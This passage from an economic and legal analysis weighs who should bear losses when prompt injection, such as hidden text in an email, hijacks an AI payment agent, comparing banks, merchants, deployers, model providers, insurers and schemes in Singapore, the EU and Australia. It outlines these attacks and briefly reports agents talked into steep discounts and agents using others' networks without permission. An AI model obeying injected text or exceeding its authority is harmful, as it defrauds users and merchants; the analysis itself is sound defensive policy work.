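Read-only access would prevent the £900 theft, but only because the agent could no longer pay any bills. Some firms let agents do more than read data, but still limit what they can do. Hong mentions Scalable Capital, a German bank that lets customers place trades through AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Customers must approve each trade, and the models can't make payments or withdraw money.

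Banks have another motive besides fear of liability. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more. 财联社 quotes figures from the investment firm Apollo showing that some American online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5% a year, while current accounts pay about 0.1% on average. A customer who moved $10,000 out of a current account could gain $320 to $490 a year. Much of that would come at the bank's expense, and it far exceeds the £18 a year that hijackings cost in the example. The chief executive of Wells Fargo calls this worry exaggerated, because customers can already move their money online in minutes.

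Banks may also want to protect their own products. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that several large American banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Because banks have so many possible motives, the current restrictions are weak evidence of how they would behave if they had to refund hijacked payments. The restrictions do show that blocking is practical and that large banks are willing to do it.

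Blocking could even make some payments less safe, because deployers whose agents keep getting blocked have a reason to make them look more human, and a bank can't give extra scrutiny to an agent's payments if it can't recognise the agent. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can look much like the customer, and Mills reports that banks already struggle to tell people from unauthorised bots.

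### If merchants bear it

In the card version of the example, the shop sends £900 worth of goods to the fraudster and then loses the money through a chargeback. Making the merchant bear the loss makes most sense when the merchant is dishonest. RUSI describes how fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose own site had closed, and how ChatGPT included some of the copies in its shopping answers. If an agent bought shoes from one of these sites, a chargeback would take the money back from the fraudster. If the fraudster had vanished, the acquirer would generally pay, which gives acquirers a reason to vet the merchants they sign up.

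An honest merchant is in a much weaker position to detect the fraud. It receives a valid card token from a known agent, along with an order for something it sells. The hidden text was in an email that the merchant never saw. The delivery address may be new, but customers also send gifts, move house and order to their offices.

A warning sign like this helps little, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents place 100,000 orders of £900 each, and attackers have hijacked 100 of them. The merchant makes £90 on an honest order and loses £810 worth of goods on a hijacked one. A new delivery address appears on 80% of hijacked orders and 10% of honest ones. If the merchant refuses every order with a new address, it blocks 80 hijacked orders and 9,990 honest ones. It gives up almost £900,000 of profit to avoid about £65,000 of losses.

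The merchant could instead refuse all agents, and most customers might then order by hand. If only 5% of them went elsewhere, the merchant would lose about £4.50 of profit per order, while accepting agents would cost it 81p per order in thefts. It would therefore accept agents unless attackers were behind more than about one order in 180. Merchants also have a growing reason to accept agents. The department store John Lewis says that the share of searches coming from AI agents has risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier, according to RUSI.

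Merchants would more likely restrict particular sales. A shop might refuse to sell gift cards to agents, because fraudsters can resell them immediately, or hold expensive orders for a few hours while it contacts the customer. A text message to the customer's phone would be safer than an email, because a hijacked agent that manages the customer's inbox might answer the email itself.

Customers would pay the rest of the loss through higher prices. They would barely notice an extra 81p on a £900 order, which is part of the problem. Those who shop by hand would help pay for thefts from people with risky agents, and nobody would pay more for choosing a risky agent. The user, the issuer and the deployer would escape the loss, so they would have little financial reason to prevent further thefts.

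Merchants could put pressure on deployers if they knew whose agent had placed each order. Hong reports that Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer service company, that would let companies see when an agent is acting for a customer. If the protocol also identified the deployer, a merchant could compare chargebacks across deployers and refuse agents from those with the worst records. But a shop with 2,000 agent orders a year would expect only two hijackings at the rate above, too few to distinguish poor security from chance. A card network could make the comparison more reliably because it sees orders from many shops.

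### Refunds that leave users some reason for care

A refund rule doesn't have to cover the whole loss. It could deduct an excess, pay only a percentage, cap the refund, or exclude users who were grossly negligent. These options have quite different effects on what users let their agents do.

Suppose raising the agent's limit from £1,000 to £10,000 saves the owner time worth £60 a year. The chance of a hijacking stays at 2% a year, but the fraudster now takes £9,000 instead of £900. Expected theft rises by £162 a year, from £18 to £180, which is more than the £60 saved. The table shows which limit the owner would choose under different rules.

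| Refund rule | Owner's expected loss with £1,000 limit | Owner's expected loss with £10,000 limit | Limit the owner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | £18 | £180 | £1,000 |
| Full refund | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Refund minus a £100 excess | £2 | £2 | £10,000 |
| Refund of 90% | £1.80 | £18 | £10,000 |
| Refund of up to £1,000 | £0 | £160 | £1,000 |

The excess has no effect on the choice of limit, because the owner pays the same £100 however much the fraudster takes. A percentage makes the lower limit the better choice only if the owner bears at least 37% of the loss. The cap works well here because it fully refunds the £900 theft and leaves the owner to bear most of the £9,000 one.

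The cap would have to apply to the whole incident, because a cap on each payment would refund ten £900 thefts in full. A low cap is also harsh on users who misjudge the risk, because it limits refunds for the largest losses, which people can least afford. Banks could reduce this problem by selling higher cover to firms that need to pay large invoices. Britain's £85,000 cap on APP refunds is too high to influence most people's settings.

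An excess does discourage very small claims, including false ones, and it gives users a reason to take precautions that require almost no effort. With a £100 excess, halving the chance of a hijacking saves the owner an average of £1 a year. That might persuade someone to switch on a setting, but not to read 240 invoices.

A gross negligence test is less predictable because the user is refunded either in full or not at all. If the test covers only extreme carelessness, setting a £10,000 limit probably won't count as gross negligence, and the owner will raise the limit. If it also covers lesser carelessness, banks could use it to reject ordinary victims, and British firms already apply their version very unevenly. The test would work better if it named specific conduct that the deployer's records could confirm, such as turning off checks on new payees after a clear warning. Failing to spot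 one fraudulent request among 12,000 shouldn't count as gross negligence.

These rules only divide the loss between the user and whoever pays the refund. Under any of them, a deployer would still save £20,000 by skipping the check.

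## What if deployers or model providers bore the loss?

If a deployer owed the user £900 for every hijacked invoice payment, it would have a reason to run the check it can skip under refund rules. In the invented example, that check costs £20,000 a year and prevents £144,000 of theft. If the model provider had to pay instead, it would gain from improvements that protect every product built on its model, but the deployer could give its agent reckless permissions without bearing the resulting losses. Under either rule, the incentive depends heavily on whether the company can pay and whether it can pass the loss on by contract.

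### If deployers bear it

The deployer sets the agent's permissions and payment limits, so it already controls most of the inexpensive precautions against redirected payments. Liability would also give it a reason to keep good logs, because it couldn't challenge a false claim without them. It would have no reason to flood users with approval requests, as long as approving a payment did not shift the loss back to the user.

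Deployers can also handle careless users better than banks can, because they can charge for risk. In the earlier example, an owner who raises the agent's limit from £1,000 to £10,000 saves £60 worth of time a year but adds £162 of expected theft. If a deployer charged £162 more for the higher limit, the owner would keep the lower one. If the deployer runs its check, which stops 80% of theft, the higher limit adds only £32.40 of expected theft. The owner would then pay for the higher limit, which is the right choice because the time saved is worth more than the added theft.

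The main difficulty is that many deployers are small. In the earlier example of a firm with only £30,000, hijackings arrived steadily, at about 200 a year. But they may come all at once, because the agents run on the same model with the same settings, and text that fools one will probably fool the others. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a fraudster hijacks all 10,000 agents and steals £9 million. The average loss is still £180,000 a year. But a deployer with £1 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only £20,000 a year. A check that costs £20,000 a year and stops four in five such attacks would save the deployer only £16,000. The firm would need at least £1.25 million before the check paid for itself.

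Such a firm could also undercut safer rivals. A well-funded deployer that ran the check would need to charge each user £5.60 a year to cover the check and the remaining thefts. The firm with £1 million could skip the check and charge £2. Unless users could see the difference, deployer liability might push them towards the firms least able to compensate them.

### Would the model provider still invest?

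If only deployers paid for hijackings, the provider would gain from a more resistant model only through higher fees or more customers. In the invented example, the provider's filter costs £60,000, but a deployer that runs its own check has only £36,000 left at risk, so no single deployer would pay for the filter. But if the provider supplied 100 similar deployers, and one filter could protect them all at no extra cost and halve their remaining losses, it would prevent £1.8 million of theft. Each deployer would gain £18,000, so any four could cover the cost together, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

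Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this problem mathematically. In the model, one provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its language model to answer customers. They make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety training, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
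3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own product, *k*.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Accidents cost the firms money, and training makes accidents rarer. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost that training can reduce. A higher *β* means training reduces this extra cost faster. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training helps a particular firm less than training on the firm's own data. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents.

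Each firm aims for a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If the target is 100 and the provider's training contributes 60, the firm adds 40. If the training contributes 80, the firm adds 20, and the product is equally safe. A rule that forced the provider to go from 60 to 80 would therefore shift some of the cost of safety from the firms to the provider without preventing any accidents. The provider's training makes the product safer only once it contributes more than 100.

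The target rises when accidents become more expensive, but less than proportionally. If *β* is 1, quadrupling *b* doubles the target. Higher penalties therefore lead to more safety, with diminishing returns.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces each firm's profit and its ability to invest. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can therefore reduce overall safety.

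The provider may invest too little because it pays for all of its training but keeps only part of the benefit. The firms would sometimes gain by paying jointly for more training, but they bargain separately, like the 100 deployers in the example. The provider invests more when it charges by subscription than by the token, because a subscription lets it collect more of the benefit.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, whether it applies to the provider's model or to the firms' products. But a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or make firms give up the technology. Subsidies for safety training avoid this problem, but the public pays for them.

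In an extension of the model, the provider also pays for accidents. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, neither safety nor anyone's profits change, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability can increase or reduce safety. It encourages investment by making accidents more expensive, but discourages investment by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the losses, which is doubtful for prompt injection, given the limits of training.

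The finding that moving liability changes nothing resembles Coase's argument about costless bargaining and depends on similar assumptions. In this extension, the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety effort as well as the fee, so a provider that pays for accidents can insist on precautions. If the provider couldn't observe those precautions, a firm that no longer paid for accidents would have less reason to take any. In the model, firms are also identical, and no company escapes liability through bankruptcy.

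The model assumes that accidents fall smoothly as training data grows. This fits bad advice or offensive replies better than fraud, where an attacker can rewrite an invoice until it works. The model also assumes that training by the provider can replace training by the firm, but a list of approved accounts blocks payments to any other account however well or badly the provider trained the AI. The model is therefore more useful for understanding who ends up paying for safety than for predicting how much money fraudsters would steal.

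### If model providers bear it

One improvement in a model can protect every product that uses it, and a large provider could survive a £9 million loss that would bankrupt many start-ups. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a template bill for American states that would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer under product liability law. One reason it gives is that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results, which it says puts them in the best position to prevent harm.

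That is a fair argument about how well a model resists hidden text. It is weaker for payments, because the provider doesn't decide whether an accounting product may pay strangers. If the provider had to cover every theft, the deployer could save £20,000 by dropping its check, and could attract customers by advertising an agent with no payment limits.

The same system can also perform much better in one setting than in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A provider liable for every deployment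 would pay for losses that depend partly on settings it didn't choose.

A model provider that bore the loss would probably raise prices. Suppose it earns £6 a year in fees from each user's invoice agent. Without the deployer's check, hijackings cost an average of £18 per user, so the provider would have to charge £24 to keep the same income. With the check, it would need to charge only £9.60. If the provider couldn't tell which deployers ran the check, it might, like a bank that must refund thefts, overcharge the careful ones or ban payments altogether, even by agents worth far more to their users than the thefts cost.

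A better response would be for the provider to allow payments only by deployers that verify new accounts, and to audit those deployers. One provider can inspect 100 deployers far more cheaply than a million users can. Provider liability would then work partly by turning providers into private safety regulators for the products built on their models. However, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps in what model providers, AI system builders and the organisations using those systems know about each other, which would make such audits harder.

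### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer may not know who is using the model, receives no fee to cover losses, and can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. If these developers had to pay for thefts, they might stop publishing models. If they were exempt, deployers could switch to their free models to avoid the higher fees of providers that had to pay.

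In Tsoy's model, if a free alternative exists, the provider charges lower fees but invests the same amount. A firm that uses the free model generally ends up with less safety overall, because no provider is adding training for that firm.

Tracing the loss to a person can also be difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine agents from several companies working together to improve a home internet connection. Some are cheap copies of an open model. By the time investigators find, months later, that the agents used other people's networks without permission, those copies no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the agent that approved the plan. The paper argues that the law must tie every action by an AI system to a human or company, much as banks must identify their customers.

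An AI agent's payments are easier to trace than most of its other actions because someone had to connect the model to a bank account or card. A deployer that builds a product on a downloaded model could bear the loss, as it would with any other model. A business owner who downloads a model and connects it to the firm's own account is both deployer and user, and would have no one else to recover the loss from.

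The Future of Life Institute's bill would keep the developer liable unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Developers who publish weights usually expect others to modify them, so a court might find even a large change foreseeable.

### When one company is both

If the loss falls on a company that is both deployer and model provider, such as OpenAI, that company can compare every precaution and choose the cheapest without negotiating a contract. With 10,000 users, it would run the £20,000 check and skip the £60,000 filter. With 100,000 users, £360,000 of theft would remain after the check, so the filter would be worth adding if it still cost £60,000 and stopped half of that theft. The user would also know which company to claim from, and the company couldn't blame a supplier.

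But if the law leaves the loss with users, the same company may take neither precaution. It also controls the logs and the terms of service, so a user cannot turn to a second company for evidence against it.

Making model providers liable could encourage more companies to both provide the model and deploy the agent. A provider can set the limits in its own agent, but it has to trust or audit an outside deployer. It might therefore charge independent deployers more or refuse to let their agents make payments. Some of this would be a reasonable precaution, but it would also protect the provider's own product from competition.

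### Proposals to make AI companies pay

In November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. The attorney was on a panel about how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an AI agent, at a conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company. The attorney's rule would often place the loss nearer to the company that holds a record of what the shopper delegated.

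It would also avoid some disputes about whether an attack took place, because a hijacked agent and a badly mistaken one can both exceed their instructions. But a court would have to decide what limits the instructions implied. In the invoice example, the agent stayed within the only limit the owner stated, although the owner plainly didn't ask it to pay a fraudster. The term "AI provider" could mean either the deployer or the model provider, which control different precautions.

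Two draft US bills, neither of which is law, target AI developers more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, drafted by Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm.

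The words "third parties" could matter a great deal for hijacked payments. A merchant that sent goods to a fraudster would probably count as a third party, and so might the owner in the invoice example, who had a contract with the deployer but none with the model provider. A ChatGPT user who has accepted OpenAI's terms might not. The clause could then protect customers of independent deployers better than customers of a company that is both deployer and model provider, even though that company controls more of the precautions.

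PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a California law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI system that they built, changed or used. Companies can still blame one another.

The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents involving agents, and a debate over how to assign responsibility along the chain of companies.

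### What opponents reply

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite approach in the RISE Act. Her bill would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would keep their ordinary duties to clients. According to the bill's findings, as VentureBeat describes them, a patchwork of liability rules discourages investment and leaves professionals unsure who is responsible.

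If deployers bore the loss and providers only had to publish test results, an accountant would be responsible for an agent that pays clients' invoices. That has some appeal, because the accountant knows the clients and can restrict the agent to their regular suppliers. The test results could also help deployers choose a safer model. But a provider that had published poor results would have no further financial reason to improve its model unless customers left.

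OpenAI has supported a narrower liability shield in Illinois. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the shield covers events such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, so it would not affect a £900 theft. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the official summary, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could satisfy these requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by entering a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

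A further objection is that even a careful provider can't stop every attack. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Strict liability would make the provider pay for the thefts that remain, which can seem unfair, but the price of an agent would then include its full cost, as with Shavell's restaurants. The objection is stronger if providers respond by withdrawing useful products, or if deployers could have stopped the thefts more cheaply.

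### The allocation in "Delegation Rights"

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose dividing responsibility according to which party can best prevent, monitor or control each risk. They mainly ask who should decide whether a user's agent may operate inside an online account. In a similar dispute, a federal court in California blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised it, even though the customers had. PYMNTS reported that the case was before an appeals court as of June.

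Zhang and Xu model a user, an agent provider and a platform that invest in making agents work before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform can block any agent, users and agent providers invest too little, because the platform could later shut them out. If users can admit any agent, the agent provider has too little reason to prevent harm to others. They therefore favour protecting access only for certified agents. This produced more total benefit than either alternative in 13 of 14 versions of their simulation, although they chose the figures for illustration.

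The table applies their proposed responsibilities to the £900 payment, treating the agent provider as the deployer and the bank as the platform.

| Party | Main responsibilities | When it might pay the £900 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the permitted scope, unsafe automation, missing logs | If it let the agent pay an account the owner had not approved |
| Platform | Careless authentication or interface security, arbitrary blocking of certified agents | If its own weak security contributed to the theft |
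| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, malicious agents, knowingly overriding required warnings | If the owner turned off a required check after a warning |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt certification, failure to update standards | If it certified an agent that obviously lacked a required safeguard |

This allocation is close to placing losses on the least-cost avoider, and it would usually make the deployer pay. But Zhang and Xu state that their model "does not derive a unique liability rule", so their simulations are not evidence for the allocation. Their model also does not treat a company that supplies only the AI model as a separate party. A deployer would have to rely on a contract with that company to recover the cost of the AI model's poor resistance to prompt injection.

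### How contracts move the loss again

A company that must by law compensate an agent's owner may still recover the money from someone else. Suppose the law makes the model provider refund the £900. The provider's contract with the deployer may include an indemnity, a promise by the deployer to reimburse it for such claims. The provider would then pay the owner and collect £900 from the deployer. If the law lets owners give up their right to compensation, the deployer's terms may instead make the owner bear the £900 loss, even though the law was meant to place it on the provider.

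The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers routinely use business contracts to shift liability to other companies. Its product liability bill would void these terms, partly to protect small and medium-sized firms. The institute has also drafted a strict liability bill that would void indemnities in favour of frontier developers and bar liability waivers and forced arbitration.

Lawyers at the American firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS reports, say that agreements between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also be sceptical of a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled. The owner in the example could therefore still have a claim against the provider or deployer, whatever those two had agreed, though the owner's own contract with the deployer might restrict that claim.

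An indemnity isn't always bad for security. In the invented example, total costs are £150,000 if the provider bears the loss and runs its filter, but £56,000 if the deployer bears it and runs its check. Even a provider with all the bargaining power would gain by leaving the loss with the deployer, because it could charge for part of the £94,000 saved. Bargaining power would affect how the two split the saving, but the deployer would run the check either way. A ban on indemnities could prevent this arrangement, although the provider might still require the check as a condition of supplying the model.

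Bargaining power affects security when the stronger company can make someone else pay for a loss that only the stronger company can prevent. A small deployer that signs a provider's standard terms, including an indemnity for the provider's losses, may not know how often the model follows hidden instructions and can't demand better training. It may also be unable to pay the indemnity. Suppose a £9 million claim bankrupts a deployer with £1 million. If the provider has no direct liability to users, it loses only a customer. If the law makes the provider pay users first and then recover the money from the deployer, the provider bears the other £8 million, which gives it a good reason to check its deployers' finances.

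Large deployers could resist these terms. A bank that buys access for millions of customers could demand test results and an indemnity from the provider, especially if it could switch to another model. A start-up is more likely to accept the terms it is offered. Legal protections that users and small firms can't sign away would therefore help most where one side has little bargaining power, while two well-informed companies could probably divide the cost sensibly.

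### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can pay victims when a deployer can't, but it can also remove the deployer's reason to take care. The table shows how much the deployer in the invented example would save each year by running its £20,000 check, if it can afford its losses and thefts happen at a steady rate. The figures leave out the insurer's own costs and profit.

| Insurance policy | Deployer's saving from the check | Does it run the check? |
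|---|---|---|
| Same premium with or without the check | £0 | No |
| Same premium, but the deployer bears 10% of losses | £14,400 | No |
| Same premium, but the deployer bears 20% of losses | £28,800 | Yes |
| Premium reflects expected losses | £144,000 | Yes |
| Cover only if the deployer runs the check | £144,000 | Yes |

The last two policies work only if the insurer can verify that the check is in use. A deployer could switch it off after buying cover or make exceptions for impatient customers. Insurers would therefore need regular audits or access to the settings, which are easier to justify for a large contract than for a start-up's.

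Voluntary insurance also does little for firms that can't pay their debts. Without insurance or a check, the deployer with £1 million faced an expected loss of £20,000 a year from one large attack. With both, it would pay £20,000 for the check and at least £36,000 for full cover, so it would rather stay uninsured. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before they could be certified. This would stop a thinly funded firm from undercutting safer rivals, but it would also make entering the market harder for small firms.

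### What cover exists in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the insurance market for AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several others work for insurers or brokers, so many of them would benefit if the market grew. They report that most insurance for agents is still "silent" cover, meaning that existing cyber, professional or general liability policies may cover an agent's failures without mentioning them. AI-specific policies are appearing, but their terms are inconsistent.

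Silent cover weakens incentives because the insurer hasn't priced the risk, so a deployer can't lower its premium by restricting its agent. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but they suggest that insurers may be charging too little.

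Trout and colleagues warn insurers not to repeat the costly ambiguity of cyber insurance. If a policy covers "computer fraud" but doesn't mention agents, the deployer may expect the insurer to reimburse the £900, while the insurer argues that an authorised system made the payment. Neither can plan properly until a court decides. With a clear exclusion, the deployer at least knows that it must prevent the loss itself or buy separate cover.

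Insurers could also borrow more useful methods from cybersecurity. They could hire testers to attack an agent before insuring it, much as companies hire people to break into their computer networks. They could also pool incident reports, ask for regular retesting, and require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Past claims alone would be a poor guide because the technology changes quickly. But an insurer that tested only with fixed text could give a large discount to an agent that a persistent fraudster could still hijack.

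Insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, which could leave more businesses without cover. Trout and colleagues think some exclusions are necessary because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 50 deployers like the one in the example and collects £180,000 a year from each, or £9 million in total. If 20 of them use the same model and one attack hijacks all their agents, claims would total £180 million, or 20 years of premiums.

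Their report therefore advises insurers to exclude losses that they can't yet insure, such as those caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. The wording of that exclusion would matter a great deal for hijacked payments. Almost every prompt injection involves a model following text it should have ignored, so an insurer could describe the £900 theft as a failure of the provider's model and refuse to pay. A deployer that could cover the loss itself would then have a strong reason to run its own check, but one that couldn't might leave the owner unpaid despite being insured.

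## Would splitting the loss, or tying it to security measures, work better?

Putting the whole loss on one company works well if that company's precaution makes other companies' precautions unnecessary. In the earlier invented example, once the deployer ran its £20,000 check, too little theft remained to justify the model provider's £60,000 filter. If the filter were cheap enough, both precautions would be worth having, and a liability rule would have to give both companies a reason to act.

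### Getting two companies to act

Suppose the filter costs £10,000. As before, fraudsters would steal £180,000 a year if nobody took precautions, the filter stops half of the thefts, and the check stops 80%. If the filter also stops half of the thefts that would get past the check, using both cuts losses to £18,000 a year.

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Theft remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
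| None | £0 | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Filter only | £10,000 | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| Check only | £20,000 | £36,000 | £56,000 |
| Both | £30,000 | £18,000 | £48,000 |

If only the deployer is liable, it runs the check, which saves it £144,000. The provider bears none of the loss, so it skips the filter, and the total is £56,000. The deployer would gain by paying the provider up to £18,000 to run the filter, but it may be unable to tell whether the filter works. If only the provider is liable, it runs the filter, the deployer skips the check, and the total is £100,000.

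An equal split, like the one between British payment firms for APP fraud, gives both companies something to lose, but too little to make the provider pay for the filter. Even with the filter in place, the check prevents £72,000 of theft. The deployer's half of that is £36,000, so it runs the check. The filter would then save another £18,000, but the provider's half is only £9,000, less than the filter's £10,000 cost. The provider therefore skips the filter, and the total stays at £56,000.

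An unequal split could work. The provider runs the filter if it bears more than 56% of the losses, and the deployer runs the check if it bears more than 28%, so a 60:40 split would persuade both. But a regulator would need to know the costs fairly accurately to set the split, and sometimes no split would persuade both. If the filter cost £14,000, the provider would need to bear at least 78% of the losses, leaving the deployer too small a share to justify the check, even though using both precautions would still be cheapest, at £52,000.

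The rule could instead depend on whether each company has its security measure in place. Under one such rule, if only one company has its measure, the other pays the whole loss. If both or neither do, the deployer pays. The table shows what each company would spend in a year on precautions and thefts combined.

| | Provider runs filter | Provider has no filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer runs check** | Deployer £38,000, provider £10,000 | Deployer £20,000, provider £36,000 |
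| **Deployer has no check** | Deployer £90,000, provider £10,000 | Deployer £180,000, provider £0 |

The deployer is better off running the check whatever the provider does. It spends £38,000 instead of £90,000 if the provider runs the filter, and £20,000 instead of £180,000 if the provider doesn't. The provider can therefore expect the deployer to run the check, in which case the provider spends £10,000 with the filter or £36,000 without it. Both companies act, and the total falls to £48,000.

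This is close to a negligence rule, except that the companies know in advance which precaution counts. But the threat of liability can be too strong. The provider avoids a £36,000 bill by running a filter that prevents only £18,000 of theft. If the filter cost £25,000, the provider would still run it, and the total would rise to £63,000. The American chip card rule could push merchants to overspend in the same way. Whoever names the measures must therefore check that they are worth their cost.

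### Three schemes that reach beyond banks

Singapore, the European Union and Australia have each extended responsibility for payment fraud to companies that don't handle the payment, or plan to.

| | Singapore | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies other than payment firms | Mobile operators | Online platforms that host content | Telecoms companies and digital platforms |
| Losses covered | Unauthorised payments after phishing | Refunds for unauthorised payments and for bank impersonation | Scam losses |
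| Who pays | The bank if it breached a duty, otherwise the operator if it did, otherwise the customer | The bank, which can recover from a platform that knew of the fraudulent content and left it up | A company that breached its duties, if a victim claims successfully |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since December 2024 | Awaiting a final vote | Rules in force, but most duties start in March 2027 |

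Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is the closest to the conditional rule in the example. It took effect on 16 December 2024 through guidelines from the country's financial and telecoms regulators, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. It covers banks, payment firms that provide protected accounts, and mobile network operators, according to the Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024). When the regulators proposed it, they said they knew of no other country that included telecoms companies in such a scheme (Malay Mail, 2023).

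Suppose a customer receives a text that seems to come from a bank, enters a password on a fake website and loses S$900. According to *Singapore Mandates Banks and Telcos Share Responsibility for Phishing Scam Prevention*, the bank pays under Singapore's framework if it failed in any of its duties. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator did not, the operator pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework has no direct fines.

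In the invented example, with the deployer first in line and the provider second, this order would lead to the same precautions as the conditional rule. The deployer would still rather spend £20,000 on the check than pay for £90,000 of theft. But users would bear the remaining £18,000, and neither company would gain by reducing it further.

According to IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023), the framework applies to unauthorised payments that arise from phishing. It probably wouldn't cover the £900 invoice, because nobody phished the owner. Its effect on fraud is still unclear. Its duties apply across the industry and cover only one type of scam, so even a large fall in Singapore's total scam losses would be weak evidence that the framework had worked.

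### The EU's plan for online platforms

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would let a bank recover some refunds from an online platform. Under the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), a platform that knew it was hosting illegal content and failed to remove it promptly must compensate the bank if the content led to a payment that the bank had to refund. Payment firms must tell platforms about fraudulent content, which makes it harder for a platform to deny it knew.

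Suppose a fraudster puts a fake bank login page on a platform. Ten customers lose money before the bank reports the page, and ten more lose money over the next month because the platform leaves it up. The bank refunds all 20, and could probably recover from the platform what it paid to most of the later ten. The platform has reason to act on reports, but little reason to look for fraud itself, since the text creates no general duty to monitor. It might even prefer not to look, because finding a fraudulent page could make it liable. Freshfields report that negotiators discussed wider liability for large technology companies but left it out.

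The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to the Council voting results cited in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so there can be no results before late 2028.

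Less prominent parts of the text are closer to the conditional rule. A merchant or its bank that fails to build the systems needed for strong customer authentication must repay the customer's bank for the resulting losses. Technical suppliers and card networks that fail to support strong authentication are liable in proportion to their failure, up to the value of the payment.

The sending and receiving banks must also monitor payments for signs of fraud. If the sending bank can't show the customer that both banks monitored a payment, it must refund the customer, and can recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank was at fault. The preamble limits refunds to payments that result from fraud, but the right to a refund does not seem to depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, so it could help the owner of a hijacked agent, who may struggle to prove that the payment was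 unauthorised.

The owner would also have a new argument on that point. Under the text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. A fraudster who uses hidden text to change the payee arguably modifies the payment. If courts agreed, a marketplace that ignored reports of a hostile listing might have to repay banks for purchases made by agents the listing misled. But the invoice in the example arrived by email, so there may be no platform to pursue.

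### Australia's broader duties

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework gives companies a general duty backed by more specific codes. The law's six principles cover governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three of them require "reasonable steps", and each industry's code lists steps its companies must take, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

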